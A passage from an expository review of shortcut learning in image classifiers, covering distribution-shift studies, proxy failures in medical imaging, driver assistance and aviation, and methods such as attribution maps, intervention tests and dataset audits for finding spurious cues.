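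Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Each image is a list of *d* numbers, and each of the two classes forms a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by *α* and their width by *γ*, and pushes them in a random direction. For any classifier that draws a straight boundary, with high probability,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

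with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. If *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, for example, a classifier that scores 95% on the old data should score about 87.5% on the new data, and one that scores 90% should score about 81.5%.

The random direction is essential because, in a space with many dimensions, a random push is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction that a given classifier uses, so it hardly affects the answers. A proxy failure, by contrast, is a push along that direction. Miller and colleagues note that the line can break down when someone who knows the models chooses the shift. Changing a hospital's scanner could unintentionally have the same effect on a network that had learned the old scanner's traces.

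The exceptions they report fit this explanation. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread, the new data come from a hospital that stains and images tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

Higher accuracy on familiar data can even go with lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, more training slightly improved accuracy on the familiar hospitals and reduced it at the new one. They found similar patterns in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these patterns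 partly because those studies included only fully trained models. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on familiar data may therefore discard one that works better on new data. Mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the relationship, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows for coloured digits. In that study, the usual positive relationship returned if training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels.

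Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line is so common because most benchmarks contain no shift that breaks a harmful proxy. On this view, Miller and colleagues' result is correct but provides little evidence about proxies. A more recent paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that averaging hides some of the damage even in existing benchmarks. The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal images from abnormal ones, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on the old data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86. They then searched for images on which the correlation was negative, and found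 a set of 55,000, more than three-quarters of the new images, where it was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on the old data tended to do worse on this set.

Because they searched for these images, they might have found some such result by chance. But they measured the correlation on models not used in the search, and it stayed positive for randomly chosen sets of images. The correlation was near zero for images that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone did not explain the effect. However, a correlation does not show how much accuracy was lost, and the effect varied greatly between datasets. In one dataset, where networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches, the largest set showing the effect was only 6% of the images. Vision-language models without special training for these tasks kept a positive correlation throughout, at 0.94 for the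 X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that this may mean little, because those models may already have seen the public images during training.

### Predicting the drop in advance

A hospital could check how well a classifier performs on its own patients by labelling a sample of their images, but this takes experts' time. Several methods instead estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. Another method recalculates accuracy on the old labelled images, giving more weight to those that resemble the new ones. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), such methods commonly assume that the link between an image's features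 and its label has not changed.

The marker example shows what happens when that assumption is wrong. At the hospital without markers, reweighting would rely on the 18,100 archive images that had none. Only 50 of those showed the disease, so the estimated accuracy would be 99.7%, when the true accuracy is 95% and the sensitivity is zero. Where the marker is no longer linked to the disease, it appears on as many images as in the archive, so the estimate would stay at 95% while the classifier missed nine in ten patients with the disease.

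Yu and colleagues tested ten of these methods on 1,444 models and 29 sets of new data. They counted a method as effective if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with the true ranking. Nine of the ten were effective on a standard set of artificially corrupted photographs. Far fewer were effective on the three datasets with strong proxies: one on Waterbirds, one on a set of chest X-rays and none on CelebA.

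Part of this failure probably comes from the design of the test. The new CelebA data showed only blond men, and two of the methods compare the mix of predicted labels with the mix in the old data. A perfect network would label everyone blond, which these methods would count as a sign of error. But the test design does not explain all the failures, because five other methods mostly worked when Yu and colleagues tried them on single categories in a dataset without such strong proxies.

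Methods for estimating a classifier's performance are improving. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust a classifier's confidence separately for each class, which lets them estimate sensitivity as well as accuracy. In tests that included skin photographs from seven other sources, this reduced the average error of the estimates from 6.6 to 5.8 percentage points for accuracy and from 20.4 to 15.0 for sensitivity. Combining several confidence scores worked even better. An error of 15 points in sensitivity is large for a hospital that needs to know how many cancers it will miss.

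Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looks for warning signs during training instead. He trained small networks on handwritten digits with a single coloured pixel that revealed the label, then used measures such as confidence and the size of the weight changes to predict whether accuracy without the pixel was about to fall behind. The predictions were right 74% of the time on new training runs and 58% on a different network design, compared with 50% for guessing. To build the predictor, Monin had to know about the pixel and test the networks without it. A developer who didn't know the proxy could not do this, and would have to hope that warning signs learned from another proxy still worked.

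## Failures found in medical imaging, driving and aviation

Medical researchers can sometimes test directly for a suspected proxy by photographing the same patient with and without it. The clearest such result concerns a product that was already on sale.

### Ink and scale bars on skin images

Doctors often mark a worrying mole with a violet surgical pen. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and others tested whether this ink misled a melanoma-detecting network approved in Europe as a medical device. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink and then with it, and also made versions with the ink cropped out.

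| Pictures | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

False alarms more than tripled in the pictures with ink. The moles were the same in both sets of pictures, which is very strong evidence that the ink caused the increase. Heat maps also showed that the ink was among the parts of the pictures that most affected the network's output. Winkler and her co-authors suggest that the network learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer because ink was more common in the melanoma pictures among its 120,000 or so training images, but they offer this only as a possibility.

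The AUC fell much less than the specificity, apparently because the ink raised the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike. The network still ranked most melanomas above most moles, but many more moles now scored above the alarm threshold, so an evaluation based only on the AUC would have missed most of the decline in performance.

Oddly, the network also did better on the cropped pictures than on the pictures without ink. Something else in the surrounding skin may have misled it, or it may do better when the mole fills the frame.

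Winkler, Sies and colleagues later tested how superimposed scale bars, the small rulers that show the size of a mole, affect a melanoma network. Sensitivity hardly changed, but four of the scale bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every harmless mole as melanoma. One scale bar also lowered the AUC from 0.953 to 0.520, barely better than guessing. The ruler beside a skin lesion is therefore a realistic example of a proxy, although here it caused false alarms rather than missed cancers.

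### Recognising the hospital

A proxy can also be spread across the whole image, so cropping can't remove it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained research models, based on the well-known CheXNet design, to detect signs of pneumonia. The table shows the models' AUC on images kept out of training.

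| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the last row, the network scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but no higher than 0.805 on the images from either hospital alone.

The explanation is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. The AUC measures how often a network ranks an image with pneumonia above one without. In nearly three-quarters of such pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A rule based only on the hospital would rank all of these pairs correctly and be equivalent to guessing on almost all the others, giving an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule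 and got 0.861.

A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to reveal it with at least 95% certainty.

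Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients to test whether the pneumonia networks used this information. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in each set but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
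| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the networks did better on pooled images from the same hospitals and tended to do worse on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that they were using the hospital as a proxy for the diagnosis. The size of the harm is much less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and each Indiana figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.09.

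With the natural mix of cases, the proxy seems to have inflated the test score more than it harmed the network's performance. The network trained on both hospitals scored best of the three in Indiana, so it would have been the right choice for a hospital there, although its AUC would have been below 0.931. Some of the other differences between hospitals may come from the labels, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

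A network trained and used at a single hospital can still rely on this kind of proxy. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out how the network did this only when they looked through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

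Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers created an extreme version of the problem by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and all the others from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The AUC was 0.995 on new images from the same sources, but only about 0.70 on images from elsewhere. Using heat maps and artificially altered images, they found that the networks relied partly on text markers and on how patients were positioned. The fall in AUC alone would not have shown this, because it could have had other causes, such as a difference in how ill the patients were.

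*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) used a richer collection of images and also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. It attributes the gap to features such as differences between X-ray machines. The networks in both papers were research models, so these results do not show that a hospital misdiagnosed anyone because a network relied on such a proxy.

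### Two scanners of the same model

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* that using only one model of scanner may not be enough to avoid such proxies. In photoacoustic imaging, a fairly new technique, a scanner sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The images can show how much blood and oxygen the tissue contains.

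Bender and colleagues found that four scanners of the same model each left different traces, from causes such as broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy. They took images of people's calves from two of the scanners and corrected the known faults as well as they could. A network could still tell the two scanners apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. When given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the original area, it still reached an AUC of 0.98 if it had the images at all six laser wavelengths.

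They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. By choosing which images to include, they varied how closely the disease was linked to the scanner. They measured this link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the scanner perfectly predicts the diagnosis. If half the people are ill and half the images come from each scanner, a coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the people on one scanner are ill and 25% of those on the other.

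A network trained with a link of that strength did well when the test images had the same link or a stronger one. Its AUC dropped steadily as the link in the test images weakened and then reversed. A network trained without the link did about equally well on every version of the test. When the link in training was perfect, the networks' answers depended entirely on the scanner.

Bias already appeared at a link of 0.25, where, in the same balanced example, 62.5% of the people on one scanner and 37.5% on the other are ill. A study across several hospitals could easily contain a difference of this size by accident. Bender and colleagues think the scanner misled their networks so easily because it was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77.

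This is some of the strongest evidence that a network used a particular proxy, because the experimenters controlled the link between scanner and disease and had an unbiased network for comparison. As the link grew stronger, heat maps shifted towards areas above the skin, where there is no tissue to diagnose. But the links were artificial, since before the selection about 55% of people on one scanner and 49% on the other had the disease, by the paper's counts. The scanners were also different versions of the same model, so two identical ones might be harder to tell apart.

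Bender and colleagues also warn that a single scanner can cause the same problem, since its sensors wear out and its software changes. If a hospital scans its healthy volunteers first and its patients a year later, a network could learn to recognise the scanner's age instead of the disease.

### Proxies that work at every hospital

Testing a network at another hospital reveals its reliance on a proxy only if the proxy's link with the disease is different there. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient already diagnosed and treated. A network that looks for drains could score well in tests at every hospital but miss the emergency patients who most need a diagnosis, because they do not yet have a drain.

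*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in a research model, whose AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 when the patient had a drain and 0.77 when the patient did not. The study compared different patients rather than adding or removing drains in the same image, so it is weaker evidence of a proxy than the ink experiment. The cases without drains may also have been harder to see, but the gap matters clinically whatever caused it.

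Zech and colleagues give a similar example. Patients who are too ill to leave the ward often have their X-rays taken with a portable machine, so a network could use signs of a portable machine to predict pneumonia. Its predictions might well be accurate at other hospitals too. But the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows that the patient is very ill, so the prediction would add little to what she knows.

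An experiment with knee X-rays shows how much irrelevant information a medical image can contain. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained research models to predict from the X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) says that a model with any real understanding should not have been able to produce the beans result.

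Diet varies with sex, ethnicity and where people live, and an X-ray can contain information about all of these, if only through bone size or the hospital's equipment. The networks probably found real correlations of this kind. Hill and colleagues did not trace each prediction to a particular feature, so their result is better evidence that many proxies exist than that any one of them was responsible. With so many proxies available, a researcher who gets a surprisingly good prediction from a medical image has not necessarily discovered anything about the body part in the picture.

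### Approved devices in large trials

Some approved products have done well in much larger studies than any of these. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening with a commercial AI system. The system sorted the X-rays by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read only the riskiest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group. False alarm rates were almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%.

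A network could find many extra cancers of one kind, raising the overall detection rate, and still miss those of another. Missed cancers are often found between two rounds of screening. In results from the same trial published in 2026, the rate of cancers found between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the ordinary screening group, so there was no sign that the AI system caused radiologists to miss more cancers.

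A German study of 463,094 women (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) also found more cancers with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. The study covered 12 screening sites, so a proxy specific to one site is a less likely explanation. But the radiologists chose when to use the AI system, so this comparison is less reliable than the Swedish one.

These results are strong evidence that a network can work in practice even if nobody knows which cues it uses, but they do not show that the networks had learned the original structure. Radiologists read every image in both studies and could have corrected many of the networks' mistakes. The Swedish trial also used only one make of X-ray machine, so it could not show what would happen if a hospital bought a different make.

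Results for other conditions vary more. Zech and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks for detecting eye disease had AUCs from 0.889 to 0.983 at outside hospitals. The networks were useful at all of those hospitals, but the range is wide enough that a hospital would want to know its own figure before relying on a network.

### Driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Crash investigators can't usually repeat an event with one cue removed. They have to work from logs, video and the manufacturer's documents, and official inquiries seldom establish which features of an image a network used.

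Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes of Tesla cars that were using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility. FSD steers and brakes but requires a driver to supervise it. It relies only on cameras, because Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021.

NHTSA's inquiry began with four crashes and had grown to nine by March 2026, when the agency closed the first stage. The nine crashes had killed one person and injured another. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until just before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

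The alleged defect has also changed. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described it as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. It is now a failure to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. This is arguably more useful to investigate, since no camera can see through thick dust, but a car that detects the problem in time can still hand over control or slow down.

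Tesla began work on an update to its detection of poor visibility in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to report too few crashes.

The second stage, called an engineering analysis, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It focuses on whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond (NHTSA, 2026). In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility it cannot recognise at all. It also asked for everything related to an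 internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". In August, NHTSA gave Tesla more time for some answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026), and the investigation was apparently still open in early December.

These crashes are weak evidence that FSD relies on a false structure. Glare and fog remove information from an image, so a network that used exactly the same features as a person would also do worse. A proxy might explain why FSD failed to detect the poor visibility, but so might a badly chosen threshold or too few foggy images in the training data. It is also hard to judge how common the problem is from nine crashes without knowing the distance driven in such conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage, but did not ask in that request for separate figures for fog or glare.

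### Flashing lights and changing labels

Experiments on emergency lights come closer to identifying a cause. Several Teslas using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, had crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested whether flashing lights could interfere with the networks that detect cars. They tried 14 light patterns on four widely used object detectors and also examined several commercial driver-assistance systems. As the lights flashed, a detector's confidence score for a car could fluctuate, at times falling below the level needed to report one.

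Because the experimenters controlled the lights, this is good evidence that flashing lights can disrupt detection. It does not prove that they caused any of the Tesla crashes. It also does not show that the detectors relied on a proxy, because a bright light causes camera flare, which can hide parts of the car that any observer would need to see. The result does show a difference between human and machine vision, since a person would rarely lose sight of a whole fire truck because its lights were on.

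A car can also fail because of how its software handles a changing label. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the vehicle first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian.

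Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions. It then treated her as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It did not brake for the next second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops.

The NTSB did not establish why the label kept changing. One plausible guess is that a person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and may have been rare in the training data. The investigators did find that Uber's engineers had built in a false assumption by making no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Being at a crosswalk is a good proxy for being about to cross the road, but it failed here much as a learned proxy would.

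The crash also had causes outside the software. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures. More consistent labelling might have prevented the crash, but so might an attentive driver or software that kept its record of an object's path when the label changed.

### Finding the runway

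Aviation has less public evidence, and much of it comes from prototypes and simulators. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an experimental Boeing system that used a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. They used software to search for conditions in which the system failed in a flight simulator. In some, the aircraft strayed far from the line, and in others it left the runway.

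The researchers sorted the failures into types and ran further tests to confirm what caused them. They then retrained the network, which eliminated several types. In a simulator they could change one condition and keep everything else the same, as Winkler and her co-authors did with the ink, so their tests provide much better evidence about causes than a crash report usually does. But a simulator can reveal only failures that depend on things it reproduces, and a real camera may have dirt on its lens or face reflections that nobody thought to include.

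Landing is a harder test of whether a network has learned what a runway is, because the network may have to find a runway at an airport that was not in its training data. Collecting enough real pictures is difficult, since they must cover approaches to many airports in many kinds of weather. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released a public dataset, *LARD*, to help address this shortage. Most of its images are synthetic views of runways generated from satellite and aerial imagery, but it also includes real footage of landings.

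The real footage is important because a network could learn something peculiar to the synthetic views, such as how they render the edges of a runway. Stojnić and colleagues found with an image generator that artificial pictures can carry traces of their own. Keeping some airports out of the training data would show whether a network had just memorised particular runways, but it would not expose a cue that every synthetic runway shares. To expose one, an engineer would have to test the network on real landings, including some in haze, rain and low sun.

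## How to find and remove a false structure

Engineers can test a network for a proxy they already suspect, such as a ruler or the way a runway's edges look in synthetic images. Finding a proxy that nobody suspects is much harder, and most removal methods require knowing what the proxy is.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by how much it influenced the network's answer. The heat maps in the ink and chest X-ray studies were attribution maps. Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly, and some multiply the gradient by the pixel's value.

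These maps work best on a small, visible proxy. In one experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a small patch served as a proxy for "dog". As the patch became more common in the training images, its share of the total score rose.

A proxy spread over the whole image is harder to find, because no particular pixel contains it. If a network classified Thesing and colleagues' striped images by adding up the brightness, every pixel would affect the sum equally, so a map of the gradients would be uniform. Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values would be worse, because the stripe's pixels are close to 1 and the background's are close to 0. The map would show a clear stripe, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the right rule.

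*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of map on networks trained to rely on a known proxy, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. On hand X-rays, the maps were fairly similar to a perfect map of the tag, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 out of 1 on average. They also gave false alarms, because they still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that did not use the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

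Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier that relied on a proxy. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with attribution maps, even among people warned about possible proxies. The only group that rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and also saw how strongly the network depended on specific concepts, including the proxy. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but their ratings of the faulty network still varied widely.

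In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, on half of each, or on none. The table shows the networks' AUC.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
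|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row clearly used the watermark as a proxy, while those in the middle row were almost unaffected by it. But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in both groups. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, whereas whether it had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, produced similar pictures.

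The heat maps were partly right, because the watermark somewhat disturbed even the networks trained without watermarks. But a heat map cannot distinguish a learned proxy from any other conspicuous mark. Violet ink is very conspicuous on skin, so the heat maps in Winkler's study add little to the evidence from photographs of the same moles with and without ink.

### Changing the suspected cue

An intervention test adds, removes or swaps a suspected cue and measures how the network's answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used one to check that their networks really relied on the planted proxies. For a cue *c* that goes with class *j*, they calculated

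score = P(*h*(*x* with *c* added) = *j*, given that *h*(*x*) ≠ *j*),

where *h*(*x*) is the network's label for an image *x* without the cue. The score is the share of images that move into the class when someone adds the cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1.

A low score does not rule out a problem. If a ruler changes the network's answer only for borderline moles, adding rulers to a random sample of images will change few labels, but borderline moles may be the ones a dermatologist most wants help with. An engineer should therefore also measure changes in the network's confidence.

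Editing a picture to test a cue may also change other things. Winkler's network did better on the cropped pictures than on pictures of the same moles without ink, so cropping must have changed something else that affected the results. One safeguard is a control edit. If the suspected cue is a ruler, for example, researchers can add a plain rectangle of the same size and check whether the ruler has a larger effect.

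Some cues are almost impossible to edit. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray, so nobody could erase that information without destroying the image. To test such a cue directly, researchers would have to X-ray the same patients at different hospitals. Intervention tests provide the best evidence that a network relies on a cue, but researchers can only test cues that they have thought of and can change.

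### Auditing the data before training

A dataset audit looks for possible proxies before anyone trains a network. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed one called G-AUDIT (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*).

1. List the attributes *A* recorded with each image, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.
2. Calculate each attribute's utility, which is how much it reveals about the label *Y*. This is the mutual information *I*(*A*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*), adjusted for chance, where *H* is uncertainty.
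3. Train a network to predict the attribute from the image, and test it on images kept out of its training. Repeat with different images kept out until every image has a prediction *Â*. The attribute's detectability is the information that *Â* gives about *A*. If the disease affects how the image looks, do this separately for diseased and healthy images, so that the network cannot infer the attribute from the disease.
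4. Rank the attributes. One with high utility and high detectability is a possible shortcut.
5. To estimate the possible harm, add an artificial marker with the same utility to the images, train a classifier on them, and test it with the marker's link to the label reversed.

Drenkow and colleagues applied this to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with "malignant" and "benign" as the labels.

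| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions, but the original height and width were still easy to detect. They suggest that the original size is a proxy for the camera or the clinic, which would leave other traces in the picture.

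Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. In the simplest case, where half the images have each label and half have the attribute, it means the attribute matches the label about 63% of the time. The photoacoustic networks already showed bias when the scanner and the disease were linked about this strongly. In the fifth step, a marker of similar utility reduced the AUC by about 0.2. This drop is close to a worst case, because the marker was always detectable and its link with the label was completely reversed.

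The audit does not show that any network uses these attributes, and an expert still has to decide which of them are legitimate evidence. Age, for example, does affect the risk of skin cancer. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not predict malignancy in this collection. A network could still be less accurate on dark skin.

G-AUDIT can also check only what someone has recorded. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets* (August 2026), Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins warned that a network might learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer. The image sizes in ISIC might reveal a difference between cameras, but the audit would miss the rulers unless someone had noted which images contained them. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts, so a cue does not have to be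 visible as long as the data record it.

The audit scores attributes one at a time, so it can also miss attributes that predict the label only in combination. Suppose cancer images came from clinic A before 2015 and clinic B afterwards, while benign mole images came from clinic B before 2015 and clinic A afterwards. If the four groups were equally large, clinic and period would each have a utility of zero, but together they would determine every label.

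### Searching for proxies that nobody suspected

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that needs the name of an attribute, such as the patient's sex, but not its location in the image. OSCAR compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute. It divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to each network. It then calculates how far the tested network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's after accounting for the balanced network's ranking. Strong agreement suggests that the tested network relies on the regions that reveal the attribute.

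The method was tested on networks trained with a very strong link between sex and the label. The agreement, a correlation that can be at most 1, was between 0.76 and 0.97 for celebrity portraits and chest X-rays, and 0.89 for brain scans. It fell as training examples that contradicted the link were added. In the portraits, the relevant regions included the lower face. In the X-rays, they were spread across much of the image, so the method can sometimes detect a diffuse proxy that a single map would not reveal.

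OSCAR still uses attribution maps, which Clark and colleagues found to be poor evidence. Comparing three networks on the same images probably helps, because conspicuous edges should affect all three maps in similar ways. The images must be roughly aligned, so the method suits chest X-rays better than street scenes. OSCAR would not find a proxy linked to an attribute that nobody thought to test.

Achara and colleagues also showed that a network can contain information about an attribute without relying on it. On the portraits, a simple classifier predicted sex from the features of a biased ResNet50 with an AUC of 0.982, and from those of the balanced one with 0.972. Yet the balanced network was far more accurate on its worst group.

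Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, search for proxies without naming an attribute in advance. They train a second model to reproduce part of the computation in a vision transformer, a common type of image network, using only a few active "concepts" at a time. The second model's weights give a map, called a concept circuit, of how concepts in earlier layers affect later ones. They then look for concepts that strongly influence a class but are seldom active in varied pictures of it. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Other researchers had already found both, which suggests the method works but does not show that it can find a new proxy.

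The search depends on the pictures used for comparison. If every picture of a freight car had graffiti on it, graffiti would be both influential and common, and the method would classify it as real evidence. Likewise, the method would miss the blue line if all the available pictures of trucks had one.

Chen and colleagues also used concept circuits to repair a network on Waterbirds. They compared the concepts it used for pictures with water backgrounds and for pictures with land backgrounds, and neutralised any that did not appear in both. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. They did not report accuracy for pictures with water backgrounds, where the repair may have removed helpful cues. The repair also required them to know that the background was the problem.

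People still have to work out what each concept means. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this in two experiments with 377 people in total. Participants saw examples of what activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture or, in the other experiment, described it in words. The median clicking score was 86 for a network trained with labels and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder, with chance at 50. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so an auditor could easily mistake a proxy for a harmless concept and feel sure about it.

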